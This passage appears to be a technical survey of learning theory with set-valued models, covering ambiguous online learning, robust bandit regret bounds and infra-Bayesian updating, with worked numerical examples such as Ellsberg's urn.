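The learner makes an overconfidence mistake if the label that occurs is outside the predicted set, and an underconfidence mistake if the set contains a label outside $h^*(x)$. If underconfidence mistakes didn't count, the learner could avoid all mistakes by predicting every label every time. The set may be smaller than $h^*(x)$ as long as it contains the label that occurs, because a learner cannot discover possibilities that never occur. The learner notices an overconfidence mistake at once but gets no feedback about an underconfidence mistake.

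Kosoy proves that for a finite set of labels, the smallest number of mistakes that a learner can guarantee over $N$ rounds behaves in one of three ways, depending on the class of hypotheses. It stays below a constant, grows like $\sqrt{N}$ up to logarithmic factors, or equals $N$. In classical online learning, where each instance has one correct label, only the first and last cases occur. Small classes with the labels 0 and 1 give examples of all three.

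In one simple example, the same instance comes up in every round, and there are two hypotheses. One allows only the label 1, and the other allows both 0 and 1. The learner predicts {1} until it sees a 0, and {0, 1} from then on. If a 0 appears, the learner has made one mistake and knows that the second hypothesis is true. If none appears, it has made no mistakes, even if the second hypothesis is true. More generally, for any class of $n$ hypotheses, a learner can guarantee at most $n-1$ mistakes. For some classes no learner can guarantee fewer, whereas in classical online learning a learner can always guarantee at most $\log_2 n$.

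**The square root of *N*.** The instances are the natural numbers. One of them, $k$, always has the label 1, and the others can have either label. The learner does not know $k$. Suppose there are $N = 10{,}000$ rounds, and an adversary repeats the same instance with the label 1 for as long as the learner hedges by predicting {0, 1}. When the learner predicts {1}, the adversary labels the instance 0 and moves to a new one. A learner that hedges 100 times on some instance may have made 100 underconfidence mistakes, because that instance could be $k$. A learner that always predicts {1} sooner makes an overconfidence mistake at least once every 100 rounds, or at least 100 in total.

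The learner can keep the total below 200 by hedging on each instance the first 100 times it appears, then predicting {1} there until it sees a 0. Hedging causes at most 100 mistakes, all on instance $k$. Each overconfidence mistake requires at least 101 rounds, so there are at most 99. With $N$ rounds and a limit of about $\sqrt{N}$ hedges per instance, the same calculation gives a total of about $2\sqrt{N}$.

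The instances are again the natural numbers, and the class contains every possible assignment of label sets to them. The adversary uses a new instance each round, so earlier rounds provide no information. If the learner predicts {1}, the adversary picks the label 0, and if the learner predicts {0}, the adversary picks 1. If the learner predicts {0, 1}, the adversary can pick either label, because the true hypothesis may allow only that label. The learner is therefore wrong in all $N$ rounds.

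The middle case arises only because feedback is missing. If the learner in the second example saw the whole set $h^*(x)$ after each round, it could predict {0, 1} on every new instance and remember the answers. It would make one mistake, when it first encountered $k$. The same trade-off occurs in apple tasting, an older problem in which the learner finds out whether an apple is good only by biting into it. The learner notices when it bites into a bad apple, which corresponds to an overconfidence mistake, but not when it throws away a good one, which corresponds to an underconfidence mistake. Kosoy shows how to translate any apple-tasting problem into ambiguous learning with the same mistake bound.

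Her algorithm for the middle case discards every hypothesis that an observed label contradicts. It then increases the weight of a remaining hypothesis each time the learner's prediction would be underconfident if that hypothesis were true. Unlike the usual expert methods, which favour hypotheses that have predicted well, it favours hypotheses under which the learner has done badly. This keeps the learner from making too many mistakes under any one of them. In the second example, each time the learner hedges on an instance, the algorithm adds weight to the hypothesis that this instance is $k$, until the learner drops the 0 from its prediction.

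These bounds assume that one hypothesis in the class is true, although it may leave most of the outcome unspecified. Kosoy reports that the classical methods do not seem to work for removing this assumption, though the attempts so far are preliminary. She also leaves open the version in which each hypothesis predicts a set of probability distributions over labels, as an incomplete model does.

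## Choosing actions with set-valued models

An agent that acts has to choose what to try as well as predict what will happen. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) extend the betting market to such agents and prove guarantees for a finite number of rounds. One of their examples is a household robot that works among people. Fixed probabilities describe the robot's own movements and the objects it handles fairly well. People are harder to model because their behaviour may depend on what the robot did earlier, and the robot can at best hope to describe them with a set of distributions.

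### Maximin regret

The interaction lasts $T$ rounds, and in each round the agent computes its reward $r(a,o)$ from its action $a$ and its observation $o$. A model $M$ assigns to each action a credal set $M(a)$ of distributions over observations. An environment $\theta$ is consistent with the model if, after every history $h$ and for every action $a$, it draws the observation from a member of that set:

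$$\theta(h)(a) \in M(a).$$

The environment can use a different member of the set in every round, and its choice can depend on the whole history and on the action the agent has just taken.

The reward that action $a$ guarantees under $M$ is its lower expectation, written $f^M(a)$, and the maximin value of the model is the largest of these guarantees, $\max_a f^M(a)$. Suppose the agent can pull one of two slot-machine arms. Under its model, a steady arm pays 0.85 on average and a fluctuating arm pays at least 0.7. The guarantees are 0.85 and 0.7, so the maximin value is 0.85. Maximin regret compares the agent's total reward with $T$ times this value, in the worst environment that the model allows:

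$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, M, T) = \max_{\theta \text{ consistent with } M} \left( T \max_a f^M(a) - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(a_t, o_t)\right] \right).$$

The agent has a class $\mathcal{H}$ of models and does not know which are true, so it needs low regret against every model in the class. Its average reward is then close to or above the highest maximin value among the true models. This lets it benefit when the environment is better than the worst case. For example, if the fluctuating arm always gave a reward of 0.95, and the class contained a model for every floor from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, all the models with floors up to 0.95 would be true. An agent with low regret against all of them would earn nearly 0.95 a round.

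The definition also makes the agent's task easier in one way. Consistency has to hold after every history, so no early mistake can lower the reward that the model guarantees in later rounds. Traps can therefore occur only within a single round.

Because the environment may react to the chosen action, the agent gains nothing by randomizing between two actions unless the randomization counts as a separate action. In the betting game with Omega, for example, answering by an unforeseeable coin toss would be a separate action, with its own guarantee under the agent's model. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) represents two-player games this way, treating every randomized strategy as a separate arm.

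### The problem of optimism

In an ordinary bandit problem, each action has one true distribution of outcomes, and a forecast close to that distribution also gets the expected reward about right. With set-valued models, a forecast can satisfy the true model exactly and still get the reward wrong. In an example from Appel and Kosoy, a true model sets a minimum reward of 0.7 for an action, the action reliably yields 0.8, and the predictor keeps forecasting 0.9. The forecast satisfies the model, so a robust predictor need not correct it.

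An agent that trusts the forecast of 0.9 keeps pulling the fluctuating arm and gets a reward of 0.8 per round, when the steady arm would have given it 0.85. After 10,000 rounds, its total reward is 500 lower than it would have been with the steady arm, and the loss per round never shrinks.

Forecasting the average of past rewards would solve this case, but it fails when the environment changes. Suppose the fluctuating arm gives a reward of 0.9 for 5,000 rounds and 0.7 for the next 5,000, which the model allows. The running average is right in the first half and too high in every round of the second, and these errors add up to about 690. Doubling the length of both periods doubles the total error.

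Appel and Kosoy therefore measure two kinds of error separately. Both measures concern the forecasts $\widehat{M}_t(a)$ for each action, weighted by the probabilities $p_t$ with which the agent takes those actions. For inaccuracy they use the squared Hellinger distance,

$$D_H^2(\mu,\nu) = 1 - \sum_o \sqrt{\mu(o)\,\nu(o)},$$

which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same outcome. The distance from a forecast to a set, written with an arrow, is the distance to the set's nearest member. An estimator has inaccuracy bound $\beta$ and optimism bound $\alpha$ if, for every true model $M$, each of these inequalities holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

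$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{a \sim p_t}\left[D_H^2\big(\widehat{M}_t(a) \to M(a)\big)\right] \le \beta, \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{a \sim p_t}\left[f^{\widehat{M}_t}(a) - f^{\theta_t}(a)\right] \le \alpha.$$

In the second sum, $f^{\theta_t}(a)$ is the expected reward in the actual environment. Forecasts that are too low make the sum smaller, so only forecasts that are systematically too high can violate the bound.

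### The Robust Universal Estimator

The estimator is a betting market with one bettor for each model and one pessimistic bettor, who profits when the forecasts overstate the reward. At the start, the pessimist holds half the wealth and the model bettors share the other half equally. Another bettor with a tiny stake bets on the uniform distribution, which keeps every forecast probability above zero.

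When the agent takes action $a$ and observes $o$, the bettor for model $M$ has its wealth multiplied by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mu_M(o)}{\widehat{M}_t(a)(o)}} + D_H^2\big(\widehat{M}_t(a) \to M(a)\big),$$

where $\mu_M$ is the member of $M(a)$ nearest to the forecast. If the forecast already belongs to $M(a)$, the factor is exactly 1 and the bettor has nothing at stake. Now suppose that under $M$ an arm pays a dollar with probability at least 0.7, while the forecast is 0.5. The nearest member is 0.7, at a squared distance of about 0.021. The bettor's wealth grows by 20.4 percent if the arm pays and falls by 20.4 percent if it doesn't. This bet is fair at the forecast's odds. If the true probability is 0.7, the bettor gains 8.2 percent on average.

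The pessimist's wealth changes by the factor

$$1 + \eta\,\big(\text{forecast reward} - \text{reward received}\big), \qquad \eta = \sqrt{\frac{\ln 2}{T}}.$$

For 10,000 rounds, $\eta$ is about 0.0083. If the forecast stayed at 0.9 while the agent kept pulling an arm with a reward of 0.8, the pessimist's wealth would grow by about 0.083 percent per round. If that wealth started at half of the total, it would exceed the total after about 833 rounds.

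That cannot happen, because the estimator sets the forecast so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. For each action it picks the distribution $\mu$ that minimizes

$$\sum_{M} 2\,\zeta_t(M)\, D_H^2\big(\mu \to M(a)\big) + \eta\,\zeta_t(\text{pessimist})\,\mathbb{E}_{o \sim \mu}[r(a,o)],$$

where $\zeta_t$ is each bettor's share of the wealth and the sum includes the uniform bettor. The first term pulls the forecast towards the models whose bettors are rich, and the second pulls it towards low rewards. At the minimum, moving a little probability from one outcome to another changes nothing to first order. Appel and Kosoy show that this condition makes total wealth the same after every possible outcome.

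In the simplest case, the only model is that an arm pays a dollar with probability at least 0.7. If the model's bettor and the pessimist each hold half the wealth, and there are 10,000 rounds, the forecast is about 0.6965. So when the models don't determine the reward, the forecast settles close to the lowest value they allow.

Both error bounds follow from the fact that no bettor can own more than everything. With $|\mathcal{H}|$ models, each model bettor starts with a share of $1/(2|\mathcal{H}|)$, so its wealth can grow by a factor of at most $2|\mathcal{H}|$. If its model is true, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the logarithm of its wealth rises by at least the total inaccuracy minus $\ln(1/\delta)$. Hence

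$$\beta = \ln\frac{2|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta}.$$

The pessimist can at most double its wealth. Since $\ln(1+x) \ge x - x^2$ for the small values of $x$ that occur here, the forecasts can exceed the rewards received by a total of at most $\ln 2/\eta + T\eta = 2\sqrt{T \ln 2}$. A second term allows for luck, since the rewards received may differ from their expected values:

$$\alpha = \sqrt{T}\left(2\sqrt{\ln 2} + \sqrt{2 \ln \tfrac{1}{\delta}}\right).$$

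For 1,000 models, a failure probability of 0.01 and 10,000 rounds, the inaccuracy bound is $\ln 200{,}000 \approx 12.2$. Each forecast of 0.5 for an arm with a true floor of 0.7 adds 0.021 to the inaccuracy, so the estimator can make at most 578 such forecasts. The bound doesn't depend on the number of rounds, and using a million models would add only 6.9 to it. Appel and Kosoy note that Bayesian updating achieves nearly the same bound in the classical case.

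Over 10,000 rounds, the bound on total optimism is about 470, or 0.047 a round. Of the 470, 167 comes from the limit on the pessimist's growth and 303 from chance. A predictor that kept predicting 0.9 for an arm with an average reward of 0.8 would overestimate by 1,000 in total, which exceeds the bound. Over a million rounds, the bound falls to 0.0047 a round.

These formulas need a finite class. For an infinite class, Appel and Kosoy choose a finite list of models such that every model in the class is within a small distance of one on the list. They then enlarge each listed model's sets to include all distributions within that distance. If a model in the class is true, the enlarged version of its neighbour on the list is also true, because it contains all of that model's distributions. If each model were a single distribution, the neighbour would usually be false. For a class with a finite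 number of adjustable parameters, the inaccuracy bound grows with the number of parameters times $\log T$.

### When to explore

Good forecasts are not enough for an agent to decide which actions are worth trying. *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (Foster, Golowich and Han, 2023) gives an example with infinitely many arms, though a million are enough to show the problem. Every arm gives a reward of 0.5 except one, which gives 0.6. One further action gives no reward but returns a noisy reading of every arm at once. The reading is a coin toss for each arm, which comes up 1 with probability 0.6 for the best arm and 0.5 for the others. Finding the best arm by trying them one at a time takes half a million pulls on average. A few thousand readings would identify it almost with certainty, but an agent that always took the action with the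 highest forecast reward would never take a reading.

The reading has the same reward under every model, so an agent that compared only mean rewards would find no information in it. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) therefore measures information by the distance between whole distributions of rewards and observations.

The decision-estimation coefficient, which Foster, Kakade, Qian and Rakhlin introduced in 2021, measures how well an agent can combine earning with learning. For single-valued models, a current forecast $\overline{M}$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$, one version is

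$$\min_{p} \max_{M \in \mathcal{H}} \left\{ \max_a f^M(a) - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim p}[f^M(a)] \;:\; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim p}\left[D_H^2\big(\overline{M}(a), M(a)\big)\right] \le \varepsilon^2 \right\}.$$

The agent chooses probabilities $p$ for its actions. The condition after the colon selects the near-mimics, the models under which these actions would produce almost the observations the agent already expects. Acting on $p$ will not reveal whether a near-mimic is true, so $p$ should earn a good reward in case one is. Other models matter less, because acting on $p$ will give the agent evidence about them.

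Appel and Kosoy make three changes for set-valued models. They replace the ordinary distance with an asymmetric one, so that a model counts as a near-mimic if it allows what the agent expects, whatever else it allows. For sets $\Psi$ and $\Phi$,

$$D(\Psi \to \Phi) = \max_{\mu \in \Psi} \min_{\nu \in \Phi} D(\mu, \nu),$$

which is zero whenever $\Psi$ is contained in $\Phi$. A forecast of 0.8 is at distance zero from a model with a floor of 0.7, although the model also allows 0.7 and 1.

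They also subtract the agent's forecast reward, $f^{\overline{M}}(a)$, whereas the classical version subtracts the model's own $f^M(a)$. The reward the model guarantees may be far below the reward the environment actually gives, and regret depends on the actual reward. The optimism bound covers the remaining gap between the forecast and actual rewards.

Finally, they soften the cut-off. In the resulting fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient, the maximum is over weights $\mu$ on models, which may add up to less than 1:

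$$\mathrm{dec}^{f}_{\varepsilon}(\mathcal{H}, \overline{M}) = \min_{p} \max_{\mu} \left\{ \mathbb{E}_{M \sim \mu,\, a \sim p}\left[\max_{a'} f^M(a') - f^{\overline{M}}(a)\right] \;:\; \mathbb{E}_{M \sim \mu,\, a \sim p}\left[D_H^2\big(\overline{M}(a) \to M(a)\big)\right] \le \varepsilon^2 \right\}.$$

A model whose expected squared distance is $2\varepsilon^2$ can still receive a weight of one half, so half of its shortfall counts.

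A two-arm example shows the effect. The steady arm now pays a dollar with probability 0.5, and the current forecast for the fluctuating arm is 0.4. One model in the class gives the fluctuating arm a floor of 0.7, and the other allows it any probability at all. Let $q$ be the probability with which the agent pulls the fluctuating arm, and take $\varepsilon^2 = 0.001$. The forecast loss from pulling it is $0.1q$ under either model. If the floor is real, the agent also misses a further 0.2, the difference between 0.7 and 0.5. The squared distance between a probability of 0.4 and one of 0.7 is 0.047, so the model with the floor can have a weight of at most $0.0215/q$ (once $q$ is above 0.0215), and the agent minimizes

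$$0.2 \times \frac{0.0215}{q} + 0.1\,q.$$

The best choice is $q \approx 0.21$, where the coefficient is about 0.041. The agent pulls an apparently worse arm about a fifth of the time, in case the floor of 0.7 is real. With a sharp cut-off, it could rule out the floor by pulling the arm just over 2 percent of the time, and would then have no guarantee if the floor were real. This was the main obstacle Appel and Kosoy met when they tried to carry over the classical algorithm.

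Using the fuzzy coefficient is equivalent to choosing the best exchange rate between information and reward. In the example, that rate is about 21 units of reward per unit of squared distance.

### From estimates to decisions

*Model-Free Reinforcement Learning with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (2022) describes Estimation-to-Decisions as a way to turn any online estimation algorithm into a decision-making algorithm. In the robust version, the agent sets $\varepsilon^2 = \beta/T$ before it starts. In each round, it gets a forecast for every action from its estimator, computes the probabilities $p_t$ that minimize the fuzzy coefficient, and draws its action from them. After each round, it discards every model whose accumulated inaccuracy exceeds $\beta$, since a true model's inaccuracy would almost never exceed that threshold.

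In the two-arm example, a tolerance of 0.001 corresponds to a class of two models, a failure probability of 0.01 and 6,000 rounds, with $\beta \approx 6$. If the forecasts stayed the same, the agent would discard the model with the floor after about 620 rounds, having pulled the fluctuating arm about 130 times for a total forecast loss of about 13. After that, it would pull only the steady arm.

Appel and Kosoy prove that for every model in the class,

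$$\mathrm{Reg} \;\le\; 2T\,\mathrm{dec}^{f}_{\varepsilon}(\mathcal{H}) + \alpha + 2T\delta,$$

where $\mathrm{dec}^{f}_{\varepsilon}(\mathcal{H})$ is the coefficient for the worst possible forecast. The last term covers the small chance that one of the estimator's two bounds fails.

To bound the first term, let $e_t$ be the forecast's expected squared distance from a true model in round $t$. If $e_t$ is at most $\varepsilon^2$, the model can have a weight of 1, and the forecast reward falls short of its maximin value by at most the coefficient. If $e_t$ is larger, the model can have a weight of $\varepsilon^2/e_t$, and the shortfall is at most $e_t/\varepsilon^2$ times the coefficient. In either case, the shortfall is at most $1 + e_t/\varepsilon^2$ times the coefficient. Since the errors $e_t$ sum to at most $\beta = T\varepsilon^2$, these multipliers sum to at most $2T$. The agent may sometimes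 lose a lot when its forecast is far from a true model, but $\beta$ limits how often this can happen.

For 1,000 models, 10,000 rounds and $\delta = 0.01$, the tolerance $\varepsilon$ is about 0.035. If the coefficient equals $\varepsilon$, the three terms are about 700, 470 and 200, or 0.137 per round in total. With a million rounds and $\delta = 0.001$, the same calculation gives 0.015 per round.

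### Which classes an agent can learn

Appel and Kosoy call a class learnable if some algorithm keeps its regret below a constant times $T^c$, with $c$ less than 1, for every model in the class. Their upper bound shows that a class is learnable if the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of $\varepsilon$ and there is an estimator whose two error bounds grow more slowly than $T$. They also prove that no algorithm can learn the class if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every positive power of $\varepsilon$. When such an estimator exists, learnability therefore depends on how fast the coefficient shrinks.

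It does not fix the best achievable rate. Leaving out logarithms and estimation error, the bounds compare as follows.

| How the coefficient shrinks | Upper bound on the algorithm's regret | Lower bound for any algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon$ | $T^{1/2}$ | does not apply |
| $\varepsilon^{1/2}$ | $T^{3/4}$ | $T^{1/2}$ |
| $\varepsilon^{1/3}$ | $T^{5/6}$ | $T^{3/4}$ |

The lower bound for single-valued models is much tighter. The definition of learnability is rather strict, since regret growing like $T/\ln T$ would not satisfy it, even though the loss per round would go to zero.

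### Robust linear bandits

The framework improves on two earlier results, the first of which is Kosoy's own. Kosoy studies bandits with many or infinitely many arms, where the agent can learn only if the arms have something in common. In her setting, the credal set of an arm $a$ consists of the distributions $\mu$ that satisfy $F(a,z,\mu) = 0$, where $z$ is an unknown parameter vector and $F$ is a known function that is linear in $z$ and in $\mu$.

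One of her examples is a city that sets its traffic lights each day. Two roads leave a residential area, one to the beach and one to the cinema, and a third road crosses both. The expected number of leisure trips and the expected traffic on the third road are constant but unknown. The split of leisure trips between beach and cinema can depend on the weather, the films and the lights themselves. It has no fixed distribution, so standard stochastic bandit methods don't apply. Adversarial linear bandit methods don't apply either, because they require each round's reward to be a linear function of the arm, and here drivers may switch roads abruptly when a red light gets slightly longer. In this simple model, one of the safest plans is to give both intersections the same timings, because the total waiting time then doesn't depend on the split.

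Kosoy's IUCB algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses that fit the data so far. It selects the one with the highest maximin value and pulls that hypothesis's best arm until the average outcome narrows the set enough. The algorithm is thus optimistic about which hypothesis is true and pessimistic about what the environment does within it. If the selected hypothesis is true, the agent gets at least the maximin value on average, so when the average reward is lower, the outcomes conflict with the hypothesis and help to eliminate it.

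With $Z$ parameters and $W$ independent equations, the earlier regret bound was of the order of

$$Z^2\left(\frac{1}{\text{sine}} + 1\right) R \sqrt{WT},$$

up to logarithms. Appel and Kosoy reduce $Z^2$ to $Z$, which matches the classical theory of linear bandits. With 20 parameters, the bound becomes 20 times smaller. They assume finite sets of arms and outcomes, but the sizes of these sets do not enter the main terms.

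The other two quantities are geometric. $R$ limits how far an error in the average outcome can distort the estimate of the hypothesis. The sine measures the angle at which the set of solutions to the equations meets the boundary of the space of probability distributions. If the angle is small, an average outcome can almost satisfy the equations and still be far from every distribution the hypothesis allows. Kosoy proves that some dependence on both quantities is unavoidable. For hypotheses that fix the probabilities of successive events given earlier ones, the sine is 1 and $R$ is at most four times the number of events.

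She also shows why her hypotheses use equations instead of inequalities. In the limit of one of her examples, the agent picks a direction $x$ in $D$ dimensions, the environment picks a point $v$ in the unit ball, and the reward is $x \cdot v$. The environment's choice is constrained only by $u \cdot v \le \tfrac{1}{2}$, where $u$ is a hidden direction. The agent can guarantee a reward of at least $-\tfrac{1}{2}$ by picking the direction opposite to $u$. If it picks any other direction, the environment can give a reward slightly below $-\tfrac{1}{2}$, and the outcome rules out only the hidden directions within a small angle of $-x$. In high dimensions it takes an enormous number of small angles to cover all directions, so the environment can do this for many rounds. Regret grows at least like $T^{(D-3)/(D-1)}$, which is $T^{1/3}$ in four dimensions and $T^{0.9}$ in 21.

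Some problems are much easier than the general bound suggests. Kosoy proves that IUCB's regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds if each over-optimistic hypothesis's predictions for its own optimal arm differ from the truth by at least a fixed gap. This result covers some repeated zero-sum games with unknown payoffs, for which earlier bounds grew with the square root of the number of rounds.

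### Robust Markov decision processes

The second application involves several decisions in a row. In a robust Markov decision process, each state-action pair has a set of allowed distributions over the next state and reward. The agent plays $T$ episodes of $H$ steps each, with $S$ states and $A$ actions, and must learn these sets from experience. Appel and Kosoy treat each episode as one round. The agent's action for that round is its policy for the episode, and its observation is the full sequence of states, actions and rewards.

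They prove a regret bound of the order of $H\sqrt{S^3AT}$, up to logarithms. The best earlier bound, from *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (Tian, Wang, Yu and Sra, 2021), was of the order of $H^2 (SAT^2)^{1/3}$. One factor of $H$ in the older bound comes from a different way of scaling rewards, so the improvement is in the dependence on $T$, from $T^{2/3}$ to $T^{1/2}$. However, the new bound grows faster with the number of states. With rewards on the same scale, and ignoring constants and logarithms, it is smaller only when $T$ exceeds $S^7A$, which is 40 million episodes for 10 states and 4 actions.

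The proof has to deal with the fact that the class of all such processes has infinitely many dimensions. Appel and Kosoy replace each process with a simpler surrogate that recommends one action for each step and state. For the recommended action, the surrogate requires only that

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\text{reward} + f(\text{next state})\right] \ge c,$$

where $f$ can be read as a value for the rest of the episode. It places no restriction on the outcomes of other actions. If the original process is a true model, so is its surrogate, and low regret against the surrogate implies low regret against the original. The agent therefore never has to learn the full sets of distributions, only which actions have which guarantees. The surrogates use inequalities, so the hardness that Kosoy found for some classes of inequalities does not extend to all of them.

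None of these results comes with an efficient algorithm. The Robust Universal Estimator only has to solve convex minimization problems, and a computer can run it when there are finitely many models and observations, but it keeps a separate bettor for every model. In the episodic setting, each deterministic policy also counts as an action, and there are about $10^{60}$ of them with 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps. Kosoy leaves open how much computation IUCB needs.

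Appel and Kosoy pose the open question of whether any polynomial-time algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ times a polynomial in $H$, $S$ and $A$. The closest result they cite is a polynomial-time algorithm by Xie, Chen, Wang and Yang for learning zero-sum games. Its regret grows as $\sqrt{T}$, but it requires the agent to see its opponent's action after each move. In a robust model the opponent stands for whatever the agent has failed to describe, so the agent usually has no such action to see.

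## Updating and planning over long histories: infra-Bayesianism

Appel and Kosoy's guarantees apply to an agent that plays many rounds under the same models, where a poor choice can lose it at most one round's reward. An agent may instead live through a single unbroken history, in which an action today changes which rewards it can reach next year. Appel and Kosoy treat an episode as one round. If we treat the whole history that way, there is no second round, so the agent must learn from the early part of the history and use what it learns in the later part. To do this, it needs a rule for updating sets of distributions.

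Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Appel have been developing since 2020, provides such a rule and a theory of learning built around it. They now describe the notation of their first posts as obsolete and recommend Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* (2025) instead. Gelb's agent minimizes its largest expected loss, which is the same as maximizing the lower expectation of the reward if the loss is 1 minus the reward.

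### Crisp causal laws

Let $\Pi$ be the set of deterministic policies and $(A \times O)^{\omega}$ the set of infinite histories, which Gelb calls destinies. A policy $\pi$ and an environment $\mu$ together determine a distribution $\mu^{\pi}$ over destinies. A set of environments $\mathcal{E}$ therefore gives a set of distributions for each policy, and adding all mixtures and limits turns it into a credal set:

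$$\Lambda(\pi) = \overline{\mathrm{ch}}\,\{\mu^{\pi} : \mu \in \mathcal{E}\}.$$

Here $\overline{\mathrm{ch}}$ is the closed convex hull. A crisp causal law is a map from policies to credal sets over destinies that some set of environments generates in this way. In Gelb's notation it has the type $\Lambda : \Pi \to \square (A \times O)^{\omega}$, where $\square X$ is the set of all credal sets over $X$. For example, suppose that after action $a_0$ one environment produces the observation $o_0$ with probability 1/12 and another always produces it. The law generated by these two environments maps any policy that begins with $a_0$ to a set of distributions whose probabilities of $o_0$ as the first observation range from 1/12 to 1.

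The hypothesis is the map, not the set of environments behind it, because different sets can be impossible to tell apart. For example, an agent might act only once, choosing 0 or 1. In one environment the observation is always 0, and in another it is always 1. In a third, the observation copies the action, so this environment behaves like the first if the agent chooses 0 and like the second if it chooses 1. Adding the third environment to the first two therefore doesn't change the set of possible outcomes for either action, so the law stays the same.

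The value of a policy under a law is the lower expectation of its discounted reward:

$$V_{\Lambda}^{\gamma}(\pi) = \min_{P \in \Lambda(\pi)} \mathbb{E}_{P}\left[(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{\,t-1} r_t\right].$$

Some policy attains the maximin value when there are finitely many actions and observations. Two policies that agree for the first $n$ steps differ in value by at most $\gamma^n$, so value varies continuously over a compact set of policies and reaches a maximum.

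The policies are deterministic, but randomizing can again count as an action. The agent sets the odds on a random number generator, and the output becomes part of the next observation. A law can therefore allow for a generator that is biased or whose output a predictor can foresee.

### A plan that reverses itself

Updating a credal set can go wrong if the agent does it in the obvious way, by conditioning each distribution on what it has seen. Ellsberg's urn is an example. It holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. A ball drawn at random is red with probability 1/3, black with some probability $p$ between 0 and 2/3, and yellow with probability $2/3 - p$.

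Someone draws a ball, and the agent can bet on "black or yellow" or on "red or yellow" for a prize of one dollar. As before, a cautious agent prefers "black or yellow", which wins with probability 2/3, to "red or yellow", whose probability of winning, $1-p$, could be as low as 1/3.

Now suppose that before the agent has to commit itself, it learns whether the ball is yellow. If it is, both bets win. If it isn't, the agent has to choose between black and red. It would seem that the agent should choose black, since that completes the plan it preferred. Conditioning on "not yellow" gives

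$$P(\text{red} \mid \text{not yellow}) = \frac{1/3}{1/3 + p}, \qquad P(\text{black} \mid \text{not yellow}) = \frac{p}{1/3 + p}.$$

The first has a minimum of 1/3, at $p = 2/3$, and the second has a minimum of 0, at $p = 0$. So the agent now prefers red, and switching to it means following the policy that guaranteed only 1/3 at the outset. If the agent foresaw the switch, it would pay up to 33 cents for someone to hold it to the original plan.

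The bet on "black or yellow" was safe because an urn with few black balls has many yellow ones, and the agent wins on those too. After conditioning, the case $p=0$ makes black look worthless, although under that same distribution the agent had a 2/3 chance of drawing yellow and winning.

Kosoy and Appel want an update that avoids such reversals. Dynamic consistency concerns two policies that differ only in what they do after a history $h$. If the agent prefers one of them after updating on $h$, that policy must have been at least as good when judged from the start. An agent could achieve this without updating by fixing its entire policy at the outset. A consistent update gives the same result but lets the agent work out its later steps when it reaches them.

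### Affine measures

The solution is to keep two extra pieces of information with each distribution. An affine measure is a pair $(m,b)$, where $m = \lambda P$ is a probability distribution multiplied by a scale $\lambda \ge 0$, and $b \ge 0$ is a number called the offset. If $f$ is the reward as a function of what happens, its value under the pair is $m(f) + b$, where $m(f) = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_P[f]$. For a set $H$ of affine measures, the agent takes the lowest value:

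$$\underline{\mathbb{E}}_{H}[f] = \min_{(m,b)\in H} \big(m(f) + b\big).$$

Before any observation, each distribution $P$ in the credal set becomes the pair $(P, 0)$. Suppose the agent then learns that an event $E$ has occurred, and let $g$ be the reward that its plan would have earned if $E$ had not occurred. Each pair changes as follows:

$$(m,\,b) \;\mapsto\; \big(m|_{E},\;\; b + m(g\,\mathbf{1}_{\text{not } E})\big).$$

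The update removes the part of the measure outside $E$ without rescaling the rest, and adds the expected reward from the removed part to the offset.

In the urn, "not yellow" leaves a measure of 1/3 on red and $p$ on black. Since yellow would have paid a dollar, the offset is $2/3-p$. The two bets now have the values

$$\text{black: } p + \left(\tfrac{2}{3} - p\right) = \tfrac{2}{3}, \qquad \text{red: } \tfrac{1}{3} + \left(\tfrac{2}{3} - p\right) = 1-p \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

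These are the original guarantees of 2/3 and 1/3, so the agent still bets on black.

The scale alone would not have been enough, because shrinking a measure also shrinks the reward under it. Suppose distribution A gave the observation a probability of 0.5 and distribution B gave it 0.01. The scales reflect that the evidence favours A by fifty to one. But without offsets, the reward under B would be at most 0.01, so B would usually be the worst case and the agent would plan for the distribution that the evidence had counted against. Now suppose the agent's plan would have earned 0.6 on average after any other observation. The offsets are then 0.3 for A and 0.594 for B. If the agent's next choice earns $x$ under A and $y$ under B, the totals are $0.3 + 0.5x$ and $0.594 + 0.01y$. A is therefore the worst case whenever $x$ is below 0.588, regardless of $y$.

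After an update, Kosoy and Appel normalize the set by subtracting the value of a reward of 0 everywhere on $E$, then dividing so that a reward of 1 everywhere has value 1. The same subtraction and division apply to every plan, so their order never changes. With a single distribution, the subtraction removes the offset and the division is by $P(E)$, which gives Bayes' rule, so a Bayesian can ignore the branches that did not occur. An agent with many distributions still has to account for those branches, because the offset differs between distributions and helps determine which one is worst.

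An infradistribution is a normalized, closed and convex set of affine measures that meets some further technical conditions. One can also describe it as a rule that assigns a value to each reward function and is monotone, continuous, normalized and concave. If the rule is also linear, it is the expected value under a single probability distribution. Concavity means that splitting a stake between bets guarantees at least the average of what the separate bets guarantee. In the urn, before the draw, a dollar bet on black or on yellow guarantees nothing, but half a dollar on each guarantees an expected 33 cents.

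The 2020 posts also used measures with negative parts. Gelb's sequence replaces affine measures with contributions, which are measures whose total may be less than 1. Since the sequence counts losses, the missing part works like a chance of losing nothing. In the urn, yellow meant a certain win, so the offset $2/3-p$ equals the probability missing after the update. The expected loss is at most 1/3 for a bet on black and at most 2/3 for a bet on red. Contributions correspond to affine measures whose scale and offset add up to 1. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism*, the fifth part of the sequence, notes that an optimizing agent can add every smaller contribution to a set without consequence. A smaller contribution never has a larger expected loss, so it never changes the worst case. Fuzzy laws are the more general hypotheses that map policies to sets of contributions.

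### The price of consistency

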